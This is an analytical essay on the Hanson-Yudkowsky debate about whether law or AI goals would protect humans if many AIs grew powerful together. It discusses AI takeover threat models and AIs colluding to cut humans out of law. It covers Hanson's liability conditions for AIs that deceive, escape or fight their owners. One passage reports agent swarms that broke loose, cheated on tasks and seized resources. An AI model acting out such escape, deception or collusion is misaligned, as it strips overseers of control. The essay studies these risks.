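# Institutions or AI goals: what would shape the outcome if many AI systems grew powerful together

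## The 2008 debate and the question of where people have leverage

People who expect AI to become far more capable than humans disagree about what would decide how humans fare. Some think it would be the goals that developers build into AI systems, while others think it would be institutions, meaning the rules that people or AIs live under and the means of enforcing them, such as law, courts, markets, contracts and property. Which of the two is more worth working on depends a good deal on whether one AI system overtakes all the others or many grow powerful together. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2008, and later writers still use much of their vocabulary.

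Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, after training in physics and philosophy and working for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky had helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 and worked on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals would remain good for people however capable it grew. In November and December 2008 the two debated in long posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a free ebook, collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate they held in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

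In 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the effects of an intelligence explosion, in which smart machines build still smarter ones. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had, and Hanson opposed it. The audience favored the motion by 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards. Both men lost supporters to the undecided, but Yudkowsky lost more. Hanson gave the win little weight because he thought contrarians usually win debates scored this way.

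### Seed AI, foom and singleton

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expected it to start from a seed AI, an initial AI designed to improve itself, whose starting goals would carry over into what it becomes. Suppose programmers ask such a system for a better way to store and retrieve memories. Because the system also stores and retrieves memories, it can install any better method it finds in itself and use the improved memory in its next redesign. In human science, by contrast, discoveries accumulated while the brains that made them stayed much the same.

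Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, used two ways of holding a bond to illustrate self-improvement. An investor who spends the interest each year collects a total that rises in a straight line, y = mt. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest has a total that grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky's claim was that feeding the output back in changes the shape of growth, not that a self-improving AI would follow this particular curve. Improvement should then either peter out or run away, and would be unlikely to settle at a pace that humans find comfortable. A reader objected under the post that m can take any value, so the equation alone does not separate fast growth from slow. That seems right, because the speed depends on how much each improvement helps in finding the next one, which the equation does not specify.

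The debaters used "foom", or local takeoff, to mean one project or system improving itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky had weeks or hours in mind, though he thought the argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

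Yudkowsky observed that most critics doubted the "fast" part of the scenario, while Hanson doubted the "local" part. Later retellings can obscure this difference. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's forecast as gradual, with many inventors building on each other's work over decades or centuries. Hanson's posts do include the many inventors, but Kaj Sotala, who summarized the debate for the ebook, noted that Hanson's transition could still be quick compared with today's economic growth.

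Hanson expected ems to come first. "Em" was his word for a whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular human mind. Projecting the trends of the time, he guessed that ems were two to six decades away. An economy of ems or AIs with many owners would be a multipolar takeoff, in which many systems of comparable power, with different owners or goals, grow together and none can dominate alone. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%. Yudkowsky himself called a fast, local jump "likely" at some point in AI's development, which is a stronger claim than that figure suggests.

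Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they use different methods. Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, wrote that Hanson prefers to extend past trends, while Yudkowsky reasons from mechanisms to events nobody has seen yet. As a statistician, Haggstrom thought Hanson's few past jumps in growth (the modern human brain, farming, industry) were too small a data set to forecast from. He leaned toward Yudkowsky but declined to say who was right.

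A foom could leave behind a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, writes that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. A singleton might contain many people and AIs pursuing quite different ends, as a liberal state does now. So a foom is only one way a singleton could form, and the singleton might itself be an institution.

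### Where leverage lies

Leverage is the extent to which action taken now changes the long-run outcome. In Yudkowsky's account, a self-improving AI first passes through a messy stage in which the changes that make it more capable may also shift its goals. Its goals freeze once it can guarantee that they will survive every later change. If by then it has also overtaken everyone else, no court or competitor can correct it. In that case, nearly all the leverage belongs to whoever designs the seed AI, and only before the process starts.

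If many AI systems grow powerful together, each has to deal with the others, and the rules for trade, settling disputes and holding property limit how far each can pursue its goals. Someone who expects that kind of takeoff therefore has a reason to work on those rules.

Up to a point the two men agreed about these conditionals. Hanson's post *Stuck In Throat* restates Yudkowsky's argument and accepts its last step, that if an AI could go from stupid to unstoppable within a week, and nobody could prevent others from trying, then the only reasonable strategy would be to build a friendly one first. Hanson added elsewhere that on those assumptions he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. But he could not accept the assumptions, above all a growth rate so high that the process would be over before rival teams could react. Yudkowsky's fallback, in case minds could not improve themselves fast enough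 to take over, was to build an institution. Human minds copied into computers might set up a constitution enforced by the operating system they all ran on, under majority control, to restrain their descendants.

Much of the disagreement over where people have leverage therefore comes from different expectations about the kind of takeoff. The rest comes from Yudkowsky's view that many AIs could exclude people as thoroughly as a single AI could.

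### Two visions of heritage

Hanson drew the contrast most sharply on December 9, 2008, in *Two Visions of Heritage*, a post about what the present hands on to the future. Hanson sees the inheritance as a slow accumulation of the designs of cells and bodies, the contents of human minds, and the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Competition produced most of it, and it carries values as well as know-how. People might move onto computer hardware as ems and later transfer the contents of minds into new designs. Beliefs and values would keep changing, with no one in charge of the change. In this view, the useful things people alive today can do are avoid disasters and add to the inheritance.

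Hanson contrasted this with a story in which a small team of geniuses, probably alive now, creates a seed AI that suddenly takes over the world. The AI needs little from human culture beyond its architecture and raw data, and can erase everything else. It then rules forever according to whatever its makers told it to value. The universe turns out well if they chose wisely, and otherwise becomes a random horror.

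Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly", and two days later he posted a list of what he did think. The most relevant correction concerns whose values the AI would receive. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection and take its goals from that, rather than from its programmers' own ideals, whether libertarian or socialist. Hanson objected that a preference for such a procedure is still the designers' preference, and that many people would regard an AI built to take over the world on that basis as an act of war. The correction matters for judging whether the plan is fair, but it doesn't affect the claim about leverage, because in both men's accounts the decisive choice is made before the seed AI starts to grow.

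Hanson also argues in the post that no one would enforce a future legal system that gave most income to a few "ancients", people from our era who live on. More limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, would probably survive because future people would want to keep the peace among themselves. Even unproductive ancients would then receive a tiny fraction of all income, which would be plenty to live on in a world that rich.

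### What makes a property right hold

A property right is a claim to use, keep and sell something, where others respect the claim and someone enforces it against those who don't. The deed to a house is a piece of paper that keeps strangers out because the police would remove them, because neighbors, banks and buyers all expect the deed to settle who owns the house, and because most people do better by trading with homeowners than by fighting them.

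Enforcement is the easiest of these supports to see, and Hanson gives a good example of its absence. In principle, a few firms could own every word in the language and charge for each use. No such system exists, partly because nobody would enforce it.

Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars* argues that a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes that it does, because the others must then fight too. Expectations can also sustain peace, since firms let themselves depend on each other when they expect other firms to do the same. Hanson concluded that loose talk of a winner-take-all race could help to bring one about. Yudkowsky thought this was true of only some technologies. If progress is smooth, no one pulls far ahead even without sharing. If it is steeper, sharing determines whether one party comes to dominate, and beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If progress contains cliffs, a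 single further discovery gives its owner the option of taking over, regardless of what everyone expected beforehand. Yudkowsky placed AI in this last category.

Of the reasons others might respect humans' property, mutual need is the most doubtful. A manufacturer leaves its suppliers' property alone partly because it wants their next delivery, and Hanson often stressed how much modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labor. But he describes his ancients as unproductive. Nobody needs their work, so their income depends only on enforcement and expectation.

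### Three questions that come apart

Participants in the debate often fail to distinguish between the number of powerful AI systems, the legal standing of humans among them, and the value of what humans would keep.

Most of the 2008 posts debated whether to expect foom or a multipolar takeoff, which is a question about how many powerful systems there will be. The answer leaves open whether those systems will keep humans inside their legal order. Yudkowsky wrote that he feared even nonlocal fooms, because the AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut "legacy humans" out of their legal systems. He returned to the point at the end of the 2011 debate, saying that even if many AIs rose together, people with biological brains that no one could upgrade might be the group left behind. A singleton also need not abolish anyone's property. Bostrom imagines one that stays almost undetectable and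 does little except guarantee security in the background.

Even if secure property rights protected a human share, whether that outcome would be good enough is a question about values. In Hanson's future, almost no one may care about what people care about now. Yudkowsky asked what good Hanson expected from such a world, and said that if the answer was nothing, almost any risk would be worth taking to prevent that world. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he would wish it, and that some changes in values did not seem terrible to him. For instance, ems might be only mildly upset at death if other recent copies of them lived on.

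Two further cases show how badly the future could go even if people and their property stayed safe. In Hanson's own model of space colonization, competing settlers without a singleton would burn up most of the resources in reach, so a person could keep a comfortable estate while nearly everything else went to waste. Strong property rights would also protect an owner who, as Yudkowsky pointed out, might run vast numbers of captive minds on private hardware and defend it against every rescuer.

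There are four main positions on these questions. Hanson holds that people should care more about sharing a working system of law with future AIs than about sharing values with them. Yudkowsky holds that goals decide the outcome even when there are many AIs, since AIs with no regard for humans could respect each other's claims and ignore ours. A newer proposal is to give AIs property and contract rights. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, claims that such AIs would not rob or kill humans, because doing so would undermine a property system they value highly. The fourth view is that institutions have protected ordinary people largely because states and employers needed those people, and that this protection will weaken as AI takes over their work.

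## Hanson's case that shared law matters more than shared values

Hanson argued for putting law ahead of values in *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog post of October 10, 2009. Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* puts the post first in a list of Hanson's main pieces on AI alignment (making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend or value). Hanson was answering two groups. Most of the undergraduates in his law and economics class had told him they wanted future robots to be weak, stupid, easy to kill and without values of their own. Two dozen experts at a workshop were happy to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that giving them the right values was very important. Hanson thought the experts were closer to the truth but still missed the main point.

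### Immigrants and retirees

Suppose people had to leave their country and choose another. Apart from wanting to be near people they already liked, they would want a place where others paid for their skills, sold them good things cheaply and did not rob or kill them. They would hardly look for a country whose inhabitants were short and sickly, and few would choose by the inhabitants' answers to surveys about values.

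Hanson thought that natives should judge immigrants in much the same way. Natives do best with capable, law-abiding newcomers because they make good trading partners. Tastes matter only a little. A newcomer who loves the same hiking trails makes them more crowded, while one who likes the same food makes it more likely that someone nearby will sell it. Hanson did acknowledge that immigrants might be numerous enough to vote down the law under which the natives prosper, or unhappy enough to revolt.

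He then applied this to robots. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be as capable as possible, provided they keep the peace, because both sides gain from trade. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans have little to sell and are more like retirees choosing a country, who can live without selling their skills but need the locals to leave their savings alone. If the robots applied the same law to humans that kept the peace among themselves, Hanson expected human savings to buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

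The analogy is weakest on numbers. Immigrants usually arrive as a minority in a country whose natives run the courts and the police. Anyone with enough hardware can copy an AI, so AIs could soon outnumber humans, and the case Hanson treated as an exception would become normal. Retirees can also move again if their new country turns against them, but humans in a world run by AIs could not. A reader commented under the post that fair markets have only existed where someone stopped the most powerful people from cheating, so a shared law would need effective ways to keep power from concentrating.

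### Why selfish AIs might keep the peace

In posts he exchanged with Yudkowsky in December 2008, Hanson explained why he expected AIs to have a law worth sharing. He argued that huge numbers of strangers cooperate because people dislike risk, fighting destroys the resources they are fighting over, and institutions such as property rights enforce deals from which both sides gain. Family ties and friendship cannot explain cooperation on that scale. He expected ems to spare humans mainly because exterminating them would threaten the institutions that ems used to keep the peace with each other, and AIs would have the same reason to spare humans.

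Yudkowsky thought this left out the evolved sense of honor and group morality that human economies depend on, which lead people to keep agreements even when nobody is watching. He wrote that a country of truly selfish people would be worse than a failed state where the police stop buses to collect bribes, because truly selfish police would shoot the passengers and loot the bodies.

Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures can cooperate. He thought such creatures might have to spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more, and that a global economy would survive. Economists' simplest models already assume agents who are selfish, know everything and live forever, so to a first approximation an economist can't tell whether the agents in a model are humans or AIs. Hanson added that AIs might be able to show they meant what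 they said by revealing the insides of their minds.

This argument gives more reason to think that AIs could trade with each other than that humans would be safe among them. Hanson noted that the simple models also assume perfect enforcement of every deal, but the dispute is over whether anyone would enforce humans' claims. Yudkowsky agreed that AIs would coordinate well, and that was what frightened him. A reader of Hanson's post wrote that lasting property rights for humans seemed "like science fiction".

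### Whether economists' models fit AI agents

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) caution against simply relabeling the people in standard economic models as AIs. Several experiments they cite found that language models behave much like textbook agents, who weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best average. But they note that other research disputes whether language models have stable preferences, and that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. They add that developers cannot specify everything they want from an agent, so nobody can be sure what it is optimizing, and that even slight differences between human and AI behavior might grow large once many agents respond to each other. Hanson's confidence therefore applies to an idealized selfish agent, and whether the AIs that companies build resemble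 that agent is still an open question.

Some of the theory that Hadfield and Koh survey supports Hanson. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can sustain cooperation even if they play only once. For example, if both players use a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither gains by switching to one that betrays. This resembles Hanson's suggestion that AIs might reveal their minds to each other. But humans have no source code to show, so the method would do little to ensure that AIs cooperate with them too.

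A model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, however, casts doubt on the idea that peace and trade guarantee humans a comfortable retirement. In it, machines can make either goods for humans or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than the rest, and the market cannot perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AIs producing AIs, and human consumption falls to zero. This happens through prices rather than theft, so a rule against taking people's property would not obviously prevent it. The model shows only that this could happen under its assumptions.

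The law that Hanson hopes humans and AIs will share also makes little provision for AIs yet. States register people and companies so that others can identify them, sue them and hold them to contracts. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents lack such a system. One remedy would be to make a registered human or company legally responsible for everything an agent does. Another would be to make the agent a legal person, with assets that a court could seize, which is closer to what Hanson had in mind. Reputation might not be an adequate substitute for courts. AIs might be very long-lived, and in a model by Harry Pei that Hadfield and Koh cite, cooperation among long-lived players always breaks down when players can tamper with the records of their past conduct.

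### How large a claim could survive

In *Two Visions of Heritage*, Hanson expected the small claims of "ancients" to survive, but not claims to most of the world's income. Yudkowsky asked him to explain step by step how a poor majority of AIs would replace the old legal system. Hanson answered only that he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies. *Prefer Law to Values*, ten months later, explains why AIs might want to keep a shared law, but not why AIs that had rejected the large claims would still honor the small ones.

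A simple calculation shows how both of Hanson's claims could be true. Suppose humans receive a share s of all income, seizing it would add p to the chance that property rights among the AIs break down, and a breakdown would cost the AIs a fraction c of all income. Leaving everything else aside, seizure pays only if s > p × c, so a smaller human share is safer. If humans receive half of all income, the AIs would be deterred only if seizure made a very costly breakdown very likely. If humans receive a millionth, an added 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a tenth of all income is an expected loss ten times larger than the gain from seizure.

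But if AIs could separate human property from their own so cleanly that p was close to zero, even a tiny share would be unsafe. Hanson thought it "far from easy" to exterminate humans while preserving the institutions that AIs need. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi adds the reason that each AI might fear being the next to lose its property.

A more serious gap is that Hanson's argument covers the small share humans might have left after the transition, while Yudkowsky was asking how the world would get there without the whole system of claims collapsing. Humans now own everything, directly or through companies and states, so s starts at one, and Hanson expects nobody to enforce a claim that large. The share could shrink peacefully if AIs kept what they earned and grew rich faster than humans did. But if humans own the AIs and collect their earnings, the human share stays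 large until someone stops honoring it.

### Rival projects and rebellious products

A developer first has to build the AIs, probably in competition with others. In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, from December 5, 2008, Hanson distinguished two dangers in such a race. The winners might treat the losers badly, which he called a problem of project friendliness, or the AIs might rebel against their creators instead of cooperating, which he called a problem of product friendliness.

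His remedy for conflict between AI projects was for them to buy shares in each other, an idea that came from the board game Imperial. Its players are bankers who lend to the countries fighting the First World War. If another country threatens one that a banker controls, the banker can fight or buy control of the attacker. If two AI projects each owned 40% of the other, the loser of the race would still receive 40% of the winner's profits, so both would have less reason to cut corners or sabotage each other.

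Hanson thought that distrust was the main obstacle to such deals. The deals also depend on the law, even though they are supposed to make it less necessary. Shares are property that the law protects, and a project that had overtaken the rest of the world could stop paying its shareholders. Cross-shareholding therefore suits the kind of takeoff that Hanson expected, in which the winner of one round still needs courts and trading partners.

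Yudkowsky said product friendliness was his main concern. Hanson thought developers already had fairly strong incentives to avoid making rebellious AIs. He allowed that regulation might be justified if an AI could be extremely destructive, because a project might keep a larger share of the gains from success than it bore of the losses from disaster. Otherwise, he thought the main risk came from the few project leaders who most overestimated their control. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and prices reflect their combined judgment, might help correct them.

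Yudkowsky thought that convincing those leaders would not be enough, because nobody knew how to build an AI that could modify itself a billion times without altering its goals. He did not think testing would solve the problem either, since the AI would later act under conditions unlike those of the tests. Hanson asked why people would learn nothing useful about AIs' later values if they slowed development and watched the AIs closely as they passed through near-human levels. This is a reasonable question, but how strongly it counts against Yudkowsky's view depends on whether there would be time to watch.

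### Building in obedience to law

People who prefer law to values still need to shape what AIs want. One reader of *Prefer Law to Values* pointed out that if engineers could make robots value obedience to the law, they would have no reason to leave out other values. Hanson can reply that AIs might obey out of self-interest, as people who would like to steal refrain because they fear prison. But self-interest only keeps AIs obedient while someone can punish them for breaking the law. Humans could do that to early AIs, but they would need other AIs to punish those far more capable than humans.

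O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, accept that developers have to build obedience to the law into AI agents. They propose that the law impose duties directly on these agents and, where the stakes are high, require developers to design them to refuse illegal orders. Their main example is government, where officials sometimes refuse to carry out unlawful orders. A state staffed by "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their superiors and indifferent to the law, would lose that protection. Penalties after the fact are weak here because legal immunities often shield officials and the state. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which evaluates the proposal, traces it to the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for someone else still have their own duty to obey the law.

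O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons why AI agents will not follow the law by default. First, developers cannot yet make AIs reliably do what their users intend, so a user who wants lawful conduct may not get it. Second, an AI that reliably did what its user intended would break the law if its user wanted it to. So the proposal needs much of the alignment research that Yudkowsky wanted, and replaces only the question of which values to build in.

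On that question, its argument is close to Hanson's. In 2024 Google's Gemini image generator produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and critics complained that the company was building its own politics into its product. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate constraint in a society where people disagree about values. O'Keefe had made a similar case in earlier posts, and in the discussion under *Law-Following AI 1* bet that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that simply pursue their objectives. This is nearly Hanson's argument about immigrants. A skeptic there replied that an AI built to satisfy human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway.

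The two proposals differ in whose law the AIs would follow. O'Keefe and colleagues want AIs to work for humans within human law. In Hanson's later period, AIs keep the peace among themselves and humans live under the same rules. An AI that obeyed whatever law was in force would obey a properly passed statute that taxed away everything humans owned, so people who rely on law-following AI also have to worry about who makes the law.

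Sharing one law may also be harder than it sounds. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that some actions are harmless when humans take them but damaging when AIs take them at superhuman speed or in huge numbers. Concepts such as criminal intent also don't carry over straightforwardly to AIs. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence. Lawyers and AI researchers have started on this work, and 32 of them signed *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

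### Foom liability

Hanson's most concrete legal proposal would hold an AI's owners responsible for the harm it does. In 2008 he compared AI developers to people who raise pit bulls, and wrote that both should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs or dogs might do. His later post *Foom Liability* turns this into a rule for AIs that show signs of a foom. Hanson did not think a foom likely, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and have few downsides if it was low.

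The proposal relies on near misses. Hanson thought that for every AI that secretly improves itself, escapes its owners and kills everyone, many others would try to hide their plans and fail, or escape but be unable to do much damage. Owners who had to pay heavily for these near misses would take precautions that also made the worst case less likely. He wanted owners to carry insurance and face strict liability, which would make them pay for harm however careful they had been, as the law already does for dynamite and pet tigers.

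The damages would be D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
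- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

Hanson left the values of M and F open to debate. With M at $1 million and F at 3, the owner of an AI that did $2 million of harm would pay $3 million if none of the conditions applied, $243 million if four did, and about $19.7 billion if all eight did. Because of M, an alarming incident would be expensive even if it hurt almost nobody.

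Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. That condition is demanding because developers could move to a country without the rule. The scheme also depends on near misses coming early enough for courts to act on them. In a foom that lasted weeks, the first serious incident might be the catastrophe itself. One reader doubted that insurers would remain able to pay.

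AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) compares Hanson's proposal with a similar one from Weil, who would let people sue AI companies over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI explains that courts would have to punish these smaller harms because, after a true catastrophe, the company would be bankrupt or there might be no working legal system left to collect from it.

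*Prefer Law to Values* relies on laws that bind the robots themselves. Foom liability binds people and companies, who already answer to courts, so it doesn't depend on AIs obeying the law. This works only while owners still control their AIs, so foom liability offers protection in the lead-up to Hanson's later period but not during it.

### What Hanson has said since

Hanson long thought there was plenty of time before human-level AI. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), he reported asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability, which implied another two to four centuries at the same pace, and longer for an AI with broad abilities. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly because people would know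 more later. Even in the much later discussion under *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, one participant understood him to expect 50 years or more.

The 2015 forecast of slow progress now looks wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the best AI in a 2024 paper solved 1.9% of a set of real coding problems, and that by March 2025 the leading AI solved 64.6% of a human-checked version of the same test. AI agents now do work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens Hanson's argument for waiting, which relied on slow progress, but not his argument for law.

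Hanson still compares AIs to immigrants, but for a different purpose. In 2009 he used the comparison to say which AIs people should want. In a later post, quoted in *Robin Hanson Asks Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, he likened concerns about AI to fears of admitting too many foreigners or giving the young too much freedom to question traditions. His 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, opposed a moratorium on AI and described suspicion of AIs as another case of "othering", or treating a group with hostility because it seems different. The comparison may explain some of the fear, but it isn't evidence about how AIs would behave.

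Hanson changed the argument more when he wrote, in the same essay, that the companies that make AIs and the customers who use them roughly choose the values implicit in what the AIs do. Readers of *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson 2023* disagreed about this. One thought that developers had no technique for choosing an AI's values even roughly, and called this the crux of the dispute with Yudkowsky. Another pointed to GPT-4, whose conduct had clearly moved toward what its makers wanted after training on human feedback. In 2009 Hanson had told people not to care very much which values robots had. Reassuring them that the values will be roughly the intended ones is a different argument, which depends on alignment going reasonably well.

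More recently, Hanson has turned to other dangers. In a 2025 interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*, he talked mostly about falling fertility and "culture drift". On the podcast The Trajectory, he warned that the present world order will probably collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive one unless it changes course radically. That prediction is a problem for his account of human retirement, because if the order that recognizes people's savings collapses for reasons unrelated to AI, the institutions that replace it will decide which of the old claims to honor.

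## Yudkowsky's case that goals decide even when there are many AIs

Yudkowsky had three reasons for doubting that law would protect people from AIs with the wrong goals. One AI might become so much more powerful than everyone else that nobody could enforce a law against it. Many AIs might keep the peace with each other under a law that left humans out. Or humans might keep their property while AIs used the rest of the universe for things that no human would value. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so an answer to one can leave the other two unanswered.

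### A winner without rivals

Courts and police can restrain only those who are weaker than the people backing the courts and police. They could not restrain an AI that had become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, so what it did would depend on what it wanted. Yudkowsky did not think such power was bad in itself. Early in his 2008 exchange of posts with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed "friendliness factors" that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead, such as how much depends on a few crucial design choices and how easily rivals can copy each other. Yudkowsky objected to the name because, he wrote, a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it didn't go around killing people or telling them what to do.

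This argument holds only if one project gets so far ahead that everyone else together could not stop it, and nobody stops it before then. The AI's goals must also be bad. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected bad goals by default, because the first self-improving AI would probably come from researchers who only shallowly understood what they were building.

Yudkowsky also argued from a rough calculation about speed. A 2 GHz processor takes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and these numbers are close together on a logarithmic scale that runs from the shortest physical time to the age of the universe. He concluded that a foom would probably take either less than a week or more than a century, and that a quicker AI would overtake any slow one. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument. It is naive because it treats every power of ten as about equally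 likely, which makes sense only for someone who knows nothing about the process. But we know that factories, experiments and human programmers take months or years to produce many things an early AI would need.

Hanson replied in *What Core Argument?* that the AI's capability would have to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude in about a week, far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. Yudkowsky answered that he had something slower in mind. An AI might take some years to reach a critical point, grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and grow further after that. This version is easier to believe, but it gives other people longer to notice. That strengthens Hanson's point that the world might spot a two-year foom halfway through and destroy the AI, so Yudkowsky had to rely on the project staying secret.

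### A law among AIs that leaves humans out

Yudkowsky's fear of a takeoff with many AIs puzzled Hanson. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* he guessed that the fear came from Yudkowsky's remark that an economy of truly selfish people would fall apart. Yudkowsky replied that the remark was about creatures with human attention spans, who can't watch everyone they employ. An AI, he said, could monitor all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers. He feared many AIs because they would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems".

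Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff. AIs that took fifty years to overtake humans could still make the same agreement once they had done so. The argument does require that AIs can trust each other's promises, that they lose nothing by leaving humans out, and that humans are too weak to make them regret it. The AIs must also want what humans own more than they care about humans.

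In the exchange printed in the ebook, Hanson answered a different part of Yudkowsky's comment, the claim that economic models leave out AIs' ability to enlarge and redesign their own brains. Hanson thought that models in which AIs buy and sell parts of minds already covered this. He did not say there why AIs would keep humans within their legal system, but elsewhere he argued that exterminating humans would endanger the institutions the AIs themselves relied on.

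Yudkowsky and Nate Soares addressed that reason in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first question whether there will be a society of AIs at all. One AI might dominate, though they consider that hard to predict. Several AIs might instead merge, or build a single successor to pursue a mixture of their goals. Even if the AIs stay separate, two of them could agree to leave each other's things alone unless they negotiate a trade, without treating most of the Earth as the property of humans, who could not resist much.

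Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could rob humans without losing the trust of other AIs, just as a person who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn does not conclude that the man steals from people. Besides observing each other's conduct, two AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or supervise the building of a third AI that both trusted. Humans could not join in deals that relied on these methods, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one made to cheat them.

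The page also describes a city whose founding law puts ordinary mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. They own most of the property, and the human residents must obey them. Yudkowsky and Soares are fairly confident that the mice would not keep most of the property, though nobody can say exactly when the arrangement would end or what government would follow.

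Hanson could agree with that, since he also didn't expect anyone to enforce a claim to most of the world's income. The mice might lose the city and still keep a shed and a daily ration of grain. The comparison with the hen does challenge his view, because it applies to small holdings too. A farmer can take a hen's eggs without putting his own farm at risk. If AIs could rob humans as safely, they would have no selfish reason to leave humans anything.

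*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a real case of AIs coordinating. AI agents started breaking loose within OpenAI in May and quickly reached the internet. Over the summer, swarms of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. This is good evidence that AIs can organize without people. It is much weaker evidence about AIs with rival owners, because these agents came from one company, and cooperating to cheat is very different from maintaining stable property law.

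### What comparative advantage does and does not promise

One common reply is that AIs would keep humans around as trading partners because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at making everything, as long as each concentrates on what it can make while giving up the least of other goods. Yudkowsky explained the principle and why he thought it would not save anyone in a 2024 Twitter thread, reposted as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

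In his example, two countries both gain from trade even though one is slower at making both goods. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If instead Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each still gets 30 of both, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

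Suppose Freedonia then becomes a thousand times faster at both. The swap still saves Sylvania five hours, but it saves Freedonia only 3.6 seconds. If Sylvania's land would save Freedonia even four seconds of work, Freedonia does better by taking the land than by trading, unless someone makes the theft unprofitable. Yudkowsky said that the usual arithmetic assumes everyone's labor goes on existing. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but they often found taking the land more profitable.

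*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a more extreme case, in which a person can make a hundred cat videos a day and the world will last for only one day. The AI would try to take the person's resources even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success, unless its goals ruled this out or it expected to lose more by trying. So comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people whose property is already safe, but it doesn't protect that property. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* likewise argues that the theory predicts gains for both sides only under certain conditions, which dealings with a superintelligence would probably not meet.

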